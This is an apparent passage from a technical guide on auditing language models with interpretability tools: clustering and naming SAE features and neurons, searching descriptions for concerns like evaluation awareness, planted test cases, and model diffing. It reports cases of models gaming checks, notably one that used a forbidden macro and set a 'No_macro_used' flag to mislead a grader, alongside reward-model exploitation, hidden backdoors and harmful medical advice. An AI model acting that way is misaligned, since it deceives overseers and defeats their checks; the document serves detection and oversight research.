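Similarity can also be measured from the model's internals, for example as the cosine similarity between the directions of two SAE features. This is fast and needs no descriptions, but features with similar directions don't necessarily fire together. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) points out that a dictionary can contain closely aligned features as long as they do not fire on the same input.

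*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) grouped features by how often they fire together, using five different measures, and compared the results with grouping by direction. The choice of measure matters because most features fire rarely. Suppose two features each fire on 100 of 10,000 passages, but never on the same one. The simple matching coefficient, the share of passages on which they agree, is 0.98, because neither fires on nearly all the passages. The phi coefficient, which corrects for how often each feature fires, is about −0.01. If the features instead fired together on 50 passages, the simple matching coefficient would rise only to 0.99, but phi would rise to about 0.49. Of the five measures, phi best predicted which features had similar directions, although all five produced a large group of features for code and mathematics.

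Counting how often features fire together can also reveal families, each made up of a general feature and several more specific ones. According to *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the general feature fires alongside each specific one, but the specific ones rarely fire with one another. A method that requires every pair in a cluster to fire together would therefore break up the family. The counts can also miss a link because of absorption. If a "math" feature doesn't fire on algebra, the counts may show no link between it and the "algebra" feature.

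*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) compares features by the contexts in which they fire. It represents each feature by the model's internal states at the tokens where the feature fires most strongly, with more weight on stronger activations. The distance between two features is the least total movement needed to turn one set of states into the other. The method works for features in different layers, whose directions are hard to compare, because every layer processes the same tokens.

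The researchers matched features between layers and had a language model judge whether the captions of each pair were similar.

| Layers matched | By context | By direction (best version) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layers 5 and 6 | 68.2% | 66.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layers 12 and 13 | 58.6% | 20.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layers 12 and 25 | 33.6% | 11.2% |

The advantage on Gemma is large, but it is based on captions and a model's assessment of them. When Cao and colleagues replaced a model's features with their matches, the model's prediction error was almost the same regardless of which method they had used to choose the matches. The method's advantage was also smaller when they used it to form groups.

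Auditors usually care most about how features affect the model's behaviour, but these effects are harder to compare. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features whose activations fit a concept were often poor at steering the model towards it, while features chosen for their effect on the output worked much better. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) found that a feature's effect usually spans several directions in the model's output, and that for operations such as copying a word from the prompt, the effect changes with the prompt. Two features can therefore have the same effect on one set of prompts and different effects on another, so a cluster based on effects may hold only for the prompts used to create it.

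### Six descriptions, grouped two ways

The wording of a feature's description can differ greatly from the feature's effect. Suppose an auditor wants to know why a model sometimes gives dangerous advice about medicines, and finds six active features.

| Feature | Description | Pushes the model towards |
|---|---|---|
| A | Names of medicines | Warning the user |
| B | Questions about whether a drug is safe | Warning the user |
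| C | Numbers of pills and doses | Giving instructions |
| D | A user in a hurry | Giving instructions |
| E | A user annoyed by earlier answers | Giving instructions |
| F | A user in distress | Warning the user |

Grouping by wording gives A, B and C (medicines) and D, E and F (the user's mood). Grouping by effect gives A, B and F (warnings) and C, D and E (instructions). Both are accurate, but only grouping by effect helps to explain the dangerous advice. Switching off the "medicines" cluster to test it would disable two features that encourage warnings and one that encourages instructions. The effects of disabling them could partly cancel out, and the auditor might conclude that the cluster hardly matters.

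### ADAG: grouping by causes and effects

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons by what activates them and how they affect the output. It starts from an attribution graph, a map of the internal units that contributed to a particular answer and how they influenced one another. One such graph shows how a model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Researchers used to sort the units in these graphs by hand into groups called supernodes.

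ADAG gives each neuron an attribution profile for each prompt, made up of two lists:

- The input attribution estimates how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation.
- The output contribution estimates how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each of the model's likeliest next tokens.

Both estimates come from gradients, which measure how much one number changes when another changes slightly. The estimates cover the whole prompt, whereas many automated descriptions focus on the words around the token where a neuron fires. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

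To compare two neurons on a prompt, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity *a* of their input attributions and the cosine similarity *c* of their output contributions. It sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2*ac* ÷ (*a* + *c*)

The similarity is zero if both values are zero. ADAG then averages the similarity over all prompts in which both neurons appear. The harmonic mean is high only if both values are high, as some invented values for the six features above show.

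| Pair | Input similarity | Output similarity | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| A and F | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| A and C | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.05 | 0 |

ADAG would probably group A with B and leave out C and F. Its groups are therefore narrower than those based on effect alone, which would include F.

The next step is spectral clustering, which treats the neurons as a network with strong links between similar neurons and looks for cuts that break only weak links. The software uses the table of similarities to compute a few coordinates for each neuron (from the eigenvectors of the table's normalized Laplacian), then runs k-means on those coordinates. The researchers chose the number of clusters by hand, using 64 for questions about state capitals and 20 for the medical experiment described below.

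Arora and colleagues compared ADAG with other methods on the capitals questions, using three measures. The silhouette score measures how much closer an item is to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. It equals (*q* − *p*) divided by the larger of *p* and *q*, where *p* is the item's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *q* is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means the item is clearly separated from other clusters, and a score near 0 means it lies on a border. The opposing-pairs measure is the share of pairs within clusters whose effects on the output have opposite signs throughout. Size variation is the standard deviation of cluster sizes divided by their mean, so a high value means a few clusters hold most of the neurons.

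| Method, with 64 clusters | Silhouette | Opposing pairs | Size variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.19 | 0.0% | 0.39 |
| Spectral clustering with an ordinary mean (best silhouette) | 0.27 | 5.2% | 2.04 |
| k-means | 0.02 | 10.3% | 4.16 |
| Ward's method | −0.05 | 12.4% | 5.18 |

ADAG clearly beats k-means and Ward's method on all three measures, and its clusters contain almost no opposing pairs, which is an advantage for steering. One variant had a better silhouette score, but it mixed opposing neurons and produced very uneven clusters. Even 0.19 is a low silhouette score, which suggests that many neurons lie near the border between clusters, and with 16 clusters ADAG scored only 0.07. Because the score is computed from the same profiles as the clustering, it can show that the algorithm separated the profiles, but not that the groups mean anything to a person.

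### How ADAG names its clusters

For each cluster, one model proposes several descriptions of the average input attribution. Another model scores them with the simulation method, but predicts attributions instead of activations. ADAG repeats this for the output contributions and keeps the highest-scoring input description and output description.

Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with those of a human expert on eight groups that researchers had previously assembled by hand.

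| Description of | Human expert | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Outputs | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The model's figures are for the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same score. This gives the model an advantage over a person who writes one description. It still did worse than the expert on some groups. For the group that produces the output "Austin", the expert's input description scored 0.67 and the model's scored 0.44.

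The scores apply to the two longer descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 then condenses both into a name of a few words, which an auditor reads first. These names vary more than they should. In the results for the capitals questions, cluster 13 is named "Oklahoma Tulsa" in one list and "Ohio Oklahoma" in another, and cluster 3 is named both "not[western southern capitals]" and "not[Arkansas Wisconsin]".

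Switching clusters off gave stronger evidence for some of their names. Switching off the "Dallas Texas" cluster lowered the probability of "Austin" as the answer to the Dallas question from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off the cluster for the first token of a capital's name made the model answer "Texas". Most of the other clusters had little effect when switched off alone.

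### The harmful-advice experiment

Arora and colleagues also tested ADAG on a safety problem. Chowdhury and colleagues had found a prompt that sometimes made Llama 3.1 8B give dangerous medical advice. In it, a user complains about the model's "ridiculous" advice, mentions five leftover pills and claims to be in a rush. In one reply, the model recommended taking all five pills at once. The rate of harmful answers ranged from 0% to 88.5% with small changes to the wording.

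ADAG grouped the neurons active across about 150 versions of this prompt into 20 clusters. The researchers then switched off or doubled one cluster at a time, generated 50 answers to the original prompt, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge them. Without any intervention, 28% of the answers were harmful.

| Cluster name | Harmful answers, cluster off | Harmful answers, cluster doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
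| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first two rows are a strong result, indicating that the word "pills" activates neurons that hold the model back from harmful answers and the word "ridiculous" activates neurons that make such answers more likely. Each cluster contains at most 23 neurons. Some of the change may come from general damage to the model, because 21% of the answers were incoherent when the "pills safety redirect" cluster was off, compared with 5% normally.

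Other names would have misled an auditor. Switching off the "medication safety deflection" cluster eliminated harmful answers, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them, the opposite of what the names suggest. Only these interventions exposed the mistakes; the correlations would not have. Across the versions of the prompt, harmful answers were rarer when the "medication safety deflection" cluster was more active, as its name suggests.

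The "urgent medication reminders" cluster, which the researchers elsewhere call "medical pronouns", is another doubtful case. They think it handles general instruction-following, which neither name conveys.

### Asking a language model to form the groups

A language model can also read the descriptions and sort them itself, without embeddings or gradients. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, did this for Gemma 2 2B, using features from transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs that imitate the computation of a layer. GPT-5 mini described each feature in the graph and then grouped the descriptions in three phases:

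1. It read the 50 most influential features, proposed groups and named them.
2. It went through the rest in batches of 50, placing each feature in an existing group, in a new one (rarely) or in none.
3. It reviewed the result, merging equivalent groups, moving misplaced features and dropping irrelevant groups.

Processing a graph of about 585 features cost around 60 cents, whereas a researcher may need one to two hours to annotate a graph by hand. Cao and colleagues found that graphs of 200 features were too long for their language model to sort in one go, and working in batches also avoids this limit.

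Patel and colleagues compared the groups with groups made by humans on 15 graphs. In the feature test, a judge saw a description of a group and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. In the text test, the judge had to pick the five out of ten passages that activated members of the group.

| Grouping | Feature test | Text test |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Model, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
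| Model, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The feature test probably favours the model, because the model formed its groups from the same kind of description that the judge reads. On the text test, which uses passages, people and the model did about equally well. The wrong options in both tests came from features that belonged to no group, so the tests don't show whether a judge could tell a group from its neighbours.

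For questions with a known intermediate step, such as the one about Dallas, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 cases. In two of the other three, it missed features that were present, and in the third there were none to find. Suppressing the groups it found lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them raised it.

Patel and colleagues then annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia sentences and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was. They reviewed ten by hand and found two worth presenting. In one, the model was completing a sentence about a highway that follows "the North". Groups related to rivers were active although the text didn't mention water, and the model continued with "Fork of the Flathead River".

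### What the instructions throw away

The prompts in this pipeline include a strict rule against grammatical groups. With narrow exceptions, the model must leave features ungrouped if they concern prepositions, punctuation, capital letters, sentence structure or the format of the prompt. The last phase dissolves any such groups that the model formed anyway, and drops groups with no clear connection to the prompt's reasoning.

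This makes a graph about Dallas much easier to read, but in an audit it could remove the evidence. A model might recognise a test by its formatting, or have a hidden behaviour that a punctuation mark triggers. The cluster that Arora and colleagues linked to general instruction-following acted mainly at the final token before the model's answer, and switching it off stopped the harmful answers entirely. A rule against structural groups might well have discarded that cluster. An auditor who uses such a rule should keep the rejected features in a separate list and check whether any have large effects.

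The pipeline can also produce groups whose members are similar but don't reveal how the model reaches its answer. Earlier research had found that language models add numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. When Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 additions, only 12 of the 1,885 group names described any arithmetic mechanism. Most referred to surface details, such as a particular digit or the plus sign. Yet on the graphs for a sample of 20 additions, the groups scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test, which measure only how closely a group's members resemble one another.

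The results depend on the unit being grouped, too. When Patel and colleagues used neurons instead of transcoder features, the model found a group for only 21.6% of them, compared with 60.2% of the features. They suggest that many neurons have no clean concept. This explanation is uncertain because the neurons' descriptions came from the texts that activated them most, and Arora and colleagues found meaningful groups of neurons in another model by comparing what the neurons do in the computation. *Circuit Insights* (2025) applies a related idea within single features. It groups a feature's example texts by the internal pathway that activated the feature, before any model describes the texts.

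### Rare behaviours in large clusters

Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 descriptions, 20 of which suggest that the audited model is hiding something. If the naming model is given a random sample of 50, there is roughly a one in three chance that the sample includes none of the 20. If it includes one, the naming model will still probably name the cluster after the other 49. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and that broad labels can hide important subtopics.

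The simplest check is to cluster each of the largest clusters again separately and see whether a distinct subgroup appears. The auditor can also read the members farthest from the centre, which fit the name least well, and have a model check every member for a specific concern. A high value on the size variation measure is an early warning, because it means that a few clusters contain much of the collection.

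### Names that claim too much

A group's name can be true of most members but not all, or describe only the most striking ones. Cao and colleagues use a test that catches some of these errors. A model writes a caption from half of a group's members, then uses only that caption to pick out the other half from a pool that includes features from other groups. If it can't, the caption was too vague or too specific to the first half. Because the wrong options come from other groups, this test is harder than those by Patel and colleagues. Taking them from the most similar groups would make it harder still.

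A person should also read a random sample of the cluster's members and count how many fit its name. If 35 out of 50 do, the auditor can report that the name fits about 70% of the cluster. It also helps to check other clusters, since Clio can produce several for the same behaviour, and an auditor who opens only one may underestimate how common that behaviour is.

A name that implies an effect, such as "safety redirect", needs to be tested by steering, since neither check is enough. Ideally, the test would include a comparison with random sets of neurons of the same size. Presenting every name with its evidence would also help. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) uses a grouping prompt that requires the model to summarize the experimental evidence for each cluster alongside its name.

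### Results that change with the settings

K-means usually starts from randomly chosen centres, so two runs on the same descriptions can give different clusters. The number of clusters matters at least as much. With 10 clusters, a concern about deception may be absorbed into a broad "conversation" cluster, while with 10,000 it may be split into clusters too small to notice. Patel and colleagues repeated each test question with five random seeds, which measures variation in the judge but doesn't measure variation in the clusters.

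To check stability, an auditor can run the clustering 20 times with different seeds and record how often two descriptions land in the same cluster. A pair that lands together in 19 runs belongs together by the similarity measure used, while a pair that does so in 8 may not. A million descriptions form about 500 billion pairs, so the auditor would test a sample of pairs from the clusters that matter. Repeating this with half and twice as many clusters shows whether a group stays together, splits cleanly or scatters. Cao and colleagues apply the same idea across different graphs, looking for features that repeatedly land in the same group. They also recommend leaving a feature ungrouped, or marking it as uncertain, if it is almost as close to another group as to its own.

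Cluster sizes are a poor basis for claims about frequency, even when the clusters are stable. If 3% of descriptions fall into a cluster named "suspects a test", that figure depends on where the algorithm drew the cluster's boundary. A better approach is to turn the name into a written criterion and apply it to every description, including those in other clusters. The count then doesn't depend on the random seed or the number of clusters.

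## How can an auditor search for a known concern?

Applying a written criterion to every description gives a dependable count, but a language model has to read them all, which takes about 5 billion tokens for ten million NLA descriptions. An auditor with a specific concern, such as whether the audited model expects someone to grade its answers, can start with a search that takes less compute and have a language model read only the most promising results.

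### Four search methods, from cheapest to most expensive

String matching finds every description that contains a given word. It takes almost no compute and suits terms with few synonyms, such as names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it on the five transcripts in which Claude Opus 4.6 switched languages. The descriptions referred early to the language Claude eventually switched to, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the early references didn't just reflect a tendency of NLAs to mention languages. "Graded" is harder to search for because it has many synonyms and also occurs in descriptions of homework and gravel.

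Similarity search embeds the query and every description as vectors, then ranks the descriptions by their cosine similarity to the query. The auditor only needs to embed the collection once and can reuse the vectors for later queries. This method finds paraphrases, but it may rank a description of a student's exam above one of a model suspecting a hidden checker, because embeddings largely reflect the general subject. It can also place "no sign of a test" close to "signs of a test", and it returns the nearest descriptions even when none are relevant.

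Reranking adds a language model that reads the top results and keeps those that meet a written criterion. Reading 1,000 NLA descriptions takes about 500,000 tokens, a ten-thousandth of the full collection. The reranker can distinguish an exam mentioned in the text from a test of the audited model, but it can't recover a description that the similarity search ranked too low.

The option that takes the most compute is an agent that reads the results and uses their vocabulary to write new queries. It can reach descriptions that no single query would find, but it may also stop at the first plausible results or drift towards a related subject. Two runs may use different queries, so the auditor should log them.

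### One query, ten descriptions

Suppose the query is "the model expects to be graded" and the collection contains only these ten invented descriptions. Four of the five relevant ones share no words with the query.

| No. | Description | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expects its answer to be graded | Yes |
| 2 | Format matches a known benchmark | Yes |
| 3 | Scenario seems staged, probably a safety check | Yes |
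| 4 | Hidden checker will score this output | Yes |
| 5 | Comment added so an automated reviewer passes this script | Yes |
| 6 | Teacher's notes on graded homework | No |
| 7 | Graded gravel for road building | No |
| 8 | Student hoping an examiner misses a mistake | No |
| 9 | Careful evaluation of several sources | No |
| 10 | Lemon cake recipe, baking instructions next | No |

The methods might perform as follows, with precision measured over the returned descriptions and recall over the five relevant ones.

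| Method | Returns | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| String match for "graded" | 1, 6, 7 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| The same, plus "test", "benchmark", "score" and "evaluation" | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 9 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Similarity, top five | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Reranking of the top seven by similarity | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Agent that adds a query about satisfying a reviewer | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/5 = 1.00 |

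The reranker misses description 5 because it was not among the top seven. The agent picks up the word "checker" from description 4 and runs an extra query, which finds description 5 but also returns the description of the student.

Description 5 resembles a real case from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told to complete a task without macros, but it used one and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, NLA descriptions presented this as a trick to mislead a presumed grader, which the model never mentioned in its output.

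In a large collection, relevant descriptions are much rarer. Suppose 200 out of a million descriptions are relevant, and a similarity search returns 1,000, including 120 of the relevant ones. Precision is 0.12 and recall is 0.60. If a reranker then keeps 110 of those 120 and 40 of the 880 irrelevant ones, precision rises to 0.73 but recall falls to 0.55.

These figures also depend on what counts as relevant. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it hard to write a criterion for evaluation awareness, because many descriptions mention the format or subject of a task without treating it as a test. Their grader accepted "Consistent with swebench task format", which names a coding benchmark, but rejected "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code". It also rejected "careful evaluation of multiple sources", which a string match for "evaluation" would return.

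Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. The 3% disagreement rate can't be the grader's usual false-alarm rate. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of descriptions independently, 78% of 50-description samples would contain at least one false alarm, but the measure flagged only 4% of internal coding sessions.

### Transluce's neuron database

In October 2024 the research lab Transluce released an early searchable catalogue for a modern chat model. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for roughly $21,000, or about 4.6 cents per neuron. Neurons in this model can activate positively or negatively, so they described each sign separately. One neuron's strongest positive activations were on words such as "east" and "eastern", and its strongest negative ones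 were on text about the Pacific Northwest. An auditor who finds such a neuron needs to record which sign matched the query.

Most of the cost came from generating 25 candidate descriptions for each sign and keeping the one with the best simulation score. For one neuron, a candidate about fragments such as "ab" and "stab" scored 0.86, while another about stability and reliability scored 0.08. If the pipeline had generated only the second, a search for "reliability" would have returned a neuron that mostly detects letters.

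On 100 neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's descriptions scored 0.55. The judge was trained on similar automated descriptions, which may have favoured them, but the automated descriptions also scored higher, 0.38 to 0.34, with a judge that had no such training.

Transluce built an observability interface on top of the database. Users could look up the neurons behind a behaviour, view them in clusters and change a whole group at once to steer the model. Choi and colleagues report that users found previously unknown false associations behind some of Llama's known failures. The interface also exposed weaknesses in the descriptions, such as "bible" neurons that fired on text unrelated to the Bible. The neuron description that omits "John" came from this database too. The automated clustering sometimes failed to produce informative groups.

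### Safe-SAIL: choosing features before describing them

Transluce described every neuron first and searched later. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) first found features that responded to safety topics and then described only those. They started with texts about politics, pornography, violence and terror. A language model rewrote each text to remove the sensitive concept while changing as little else as possible, which gave 10,000 pairs.

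The researchers kept a feature if it passed a threshold for both precision and recall. Suppose a feature fires on 300 of 1,000 texts with the concept and on 100 of the 1,000 altered versions. Its precision is 300 ÷ 400, or 0.75, and its recall is 300 ÷ 1,000, or 0.30. This search happens before the descriptions exist, so it doesn't depend on their wording.

The resulting database covers 1,758 features of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. Users can enter a text and see the most active safety features at each token, with their descriptions and scores. A map places features with similar descriptions close together. Weng and colleagues used the database to study how the model encodes real-world entities linked to pornography and how it handles sexually explicit concepts from layer to layer. They found 309 pornography features across five layers.

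The descriptions are rough. At the layer the researchers studied most closely, the best SAE setting had an average simulation score of 0.29, although they consider anything above 0.2 understandable to people. An auditor could use a database of these descriptions to find candidate features, but would need to read the texts that activate those features before relying on the descriptions.

### Neurons as untrained detectors of harmful text

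If a search finds the right neurons, their activations should help find the right texts. Shone and Dunlap tested this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons in open models, without labelled examples, using three kinds of evidence: the passages that activated each neuron most, its automated description, and a Jacobian lens readout of the words it promotes.

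The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the models about as well as trained methods did. These results are encouraging for auditors who have a concern but no examples of it. They are weaker evidence that searching descriptions alone would work, because the passages and lens readouts could have made up for a bad description.

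Auditors who do have examples can get good results from a small number. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) used 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to find a direction in a model's activations that separates the two. Across 12 small models, a harmful text scored higher than a harmless one about 98% of the time. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts, the method caught about 80% of harmful ones. At that threshold, most flags would be false if only one text in 1,000 were harmful.

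Another option is to ask a language model directly whether a text is harmful. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found this a reasonable baseline when compute is not a constraint, though classifiers trained on activations can do substantially better with enough data. An auditor with no labeled examples could use neurons to find some likely ones, label them by hand and train a classifier on them. The classifier might miss the same kinds of harmful text that the neurons miss, so the examples should also include some from other sources.

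### Why a search may find nothing

An empty result can mean that the model doesn't have the problem, but there are several other explanations.

The dictionary may have no feature for the concept. Weng and colleagues trained several SAEs on the same layer of the same model, varying how many features could be active at once.

| Features active at once | Reconstruction error | Safety features found |
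|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The SAE with the lowest error had no features that passed the safety filter. An auditor who chose it for its low error would find nothing, even though the model's knowledge of these topics was the same whichever SAE was used.

The auditor may also be looking at the wrong layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in its reward model, the model that scores answers during training. Descriptions from an NLA for a layer just before the midpoint mentioned reward-model bias. Descriptions from NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases, but not reward-model bias itself. An SAE trained at the earlier layer had features for individual biases,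 such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general.

In other cases the feature exists but has a bad description. On Neuronpedia, Gemini 2.0 Flash described one feature of Llama 3.1 8B as "Code/syntax related", while o4-mini described it as firing on words used in refusals involving harmful content. A search for "refusal" would find only the second description. For another feature, Neuronpedia lists three descriptions by different models: negative situations, common function words, and administrative text. Weng and colleagues found that 80% of descriptions by DeepSeek-R1 passed their threshold of 0.2, compared with 43% of those by QwQ-32B.

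Finally, an accurate description may use different words from the query. Searching by example can get around both bad descriptions and bad queries. Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope* page, which covers SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, offers description search and also search by inference, where the user enters a text and sees which features fire on it.

### Testing the search with a planted case

To find out which explanation applies, an auditor can create transcripts known to contain the concern and controls that lack it but are otherwise as similar as possible, then run the same search on both.

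An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues would suit the query about grading. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but included a formula in its standing instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number, whereas without the formula it always gave an odd one. It never mentioned the reward, but NLA descriptions did. The change in behaviour is evidence, independent of the descriptions, that the formula influenced the model. An auditor who wanted to use the prompt would first have to confirm that it still produces this change, which depended on small details and did not appear on Anthropic's public service.

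| Result on planted cases | Likely explanation for the empty search | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The search finds them but not the controls | The concern is absent from the audited transcripts, or harder to detect there | Try subtler planted cases |
| The search misses them, but a person finds the concern in the descriptions | Bad query | Add the wording found and search again |
| Features fire on them but not on the controls, and their descriptions don't mention the concern | Bad descriptions | Have another model describe those features |
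| No feature or description separates them from the controls | No feature, or the wrong layer or tokens | Try another layer, more tokens or a trained classifier |

With tens of thousands of features, some will separate the two groups by chance. The auditor should pick features using half of the pairs and check them on the other half.

The planted cases also give an estimate of recall. If the search finds 18 of 20, its estimated recall on such cases is 90%, although with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. Recall on real cases may be lower, since planted ones tend to be obvious.

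Steering can make them less obvious. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude towards evaluation awareness by subtracting its activations on a matched control prompt from those on a prompt stating that it was being tested, then adding the difference to its activations during other tasks. A strength of 0.1 was enough to raise the NLA measure on all six evaluations they tried. An auditor could reduce the strength step by step and note where the search stops finding the concern.

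Some concerns are hard to plant realistically. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger) may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other methods can detect it. An NLA search could then succeed on every planted case and still miss the backdoor.

A planted case also tests only a concern the auditor has already thought of. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what question would have led them to the early references to Russian.

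## How can unknown problems be found?

Researchers noticed the early references to Russian because they read descriptions of odd transcripts with no query in mind. Nobody can read ten million descriptions that way, but software can select which ones to read. It can pick out descriptions that are rare or very different from all the others, or those that occur more often than in a baseline, such as an earlier version of the model.

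### Rare descriptions

Software can compute how rare each description is from the vectors used for similarity search. The score is the distance from a description to, say, its tenth-nearest neighbour, so isolated descriptions score highest. The auditor reads the highest-scoring descriptions first.

Most of what the auditor reads will be noise. Suppose 50 out of ten million descriptions point to a real problem, and 25 of those 50 are among the 10,000 most isolated descriptions. That would be an excellent result, because a random sample of 10,000 would probably include none of the 50, but the auditor would still have to read 400 descriptions for every useful one.

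The other 9,975 stand out for reasons unrelated to safety. Some come from conversations about subjects that few users raise, such as falconry. Others contain invented names or quotations, which may not resemble anything else in the collection. Badly written descriptions also stand out, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the writing quality of NLA descriptions declined steadily over training.

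Searching for isolated descriptions also misses common problems. If, in 3% of its transcripts, a model suspects it is being tested, a large collection will contain many similar descriptions of that suspicion, and none will be isolated. The search can even miss a single strange transcript, because neighbouring tokens within it get similar descriptions.

The search works better if the software ignores neighbours from the same transcript and measures distance from a baseline collection instead of the audited one. The most promising descriptions are then far from everything in the baseline but close to descriptions from several other audited transcripts, which a one-off invention would not be.

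### Choosing a baseline

Researchers call the comparison of two models "model diffing". Anthropic likens it to an editor checking next year's edition of an encyclopedia, who uses a change tracker to find the new entries instead of rereading everything. The editor gets a clean list of additions, but finetuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can adjust numbers throughout a model, so the auditor gets a ranking of larger and smaller changes. Model diffing also misses any fault that the audited model shares with its baseline, just as the change tracker misses an error that was already in last year's edition.

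| Baseline | What may explain a difference | What the comparison hides |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the model, same prompts | The training in between | Problems older than that training |
| Another checkpoint from the same training run | One stage of the training | Problems that began before both checkpoints |
| The same model in ordinary use | The test, or the people using the model | Behaviour that is the same everywhere |
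| Other companies' models, same prompts | Whatever is distinctive about this model | Faults that all the models share |

The same tool should describe both sides of a comparison, because differences between two tools' descriptions might come from the tools themselves. Two separately trained SAEs may have few features in common, and two NLAs may word the same content differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that an NLA trained on one version of a model seems to transfer well to other finetuned versions, although they did not study this carefully.

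### The arithmetic of a comparison

If a pattern appears in *a* of *n* audited transcripts and *b* of *m* baseline transcripts, the auditor can compare the rates *a* ÷ *n* and *b* ÷ *m* by taking their difference or their ratio. The difference favours common patterns, since even a tenfold rise from 0.1% to 1% is only 0.9 percentage points. The ratio favours very rare patterns and is undefined when the baseline count is zero.

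The log-odds ratio with smoothing avoids the division by zero. The odds of a pattern are the number of transcripts with it divided by the number without it. Adding 0.5 to every count keeps all the values finite:

*L* = ln[(*a* + 0.5) ÷ (*n* − *a* + 0.5)] − ln[(*b* + 0.5) ÷ (*m* − *b* + 0.5)]

An *L* of 0 means equal odds, and an *L* of 1.6 means the odds are about five times as high in the audited transcripts. The uncertainty of *L* depends mostly on the smallest counts. The standard error of *L* is the square root of the sum of 1 ÷ (count + 0.5) over all four counts, and *z* is *L* divided by that error. A *z* above about 2 would be unusual if the true rates were equal, though an auditor who tests thousands of patterns needs a stricter threshold.

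In this invented example, an auditor has 1,000 transcripts from a new model and 1,000 from the old one, all from ordinary use, with 50 descriptions for each transcript.

| Pattern in the descriptions | New | Old | Difference | Ratio | *L* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly closing remarks | 620 | 540 | 8.0 points | 1.15 | 0.33 | 3.6 |
| A grader will check the output | 40 | 8 | 3.2 points | 5.0 | 1.59 | 4.2 |
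| A file to hide from the user | 3 | 0 | 0.3 points | undefined | 1.95 | 1.3 |
| Falconry | 1 | 0 | 0.1 points | undefined | 1.10 | 0.7 |

Ranking by the difference puts friendly remarks first, and ranking by *L* alone puts the hidden file first, based on only three transcripts. Ranking by *z* puts the grader first, which is probably what the auditor would want. The hidden file could still matter more than anything else in the table. It scores low only because three cases against none are weak evidence of a change between the models, and an auditor can read all three transcripts in full.

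The table counts transcripts because descriptions from one transcript are not independent. The single conversation about falconry might produce 45 descriptions that mention it. If the auditor counted descriptions, the comparison would be 45 out of 50,000 against 0 out of 50,000, and *z* would rise from 0.7 to 3.2, making one conversation look like a change in the model.

### Comparing texts through SAE features

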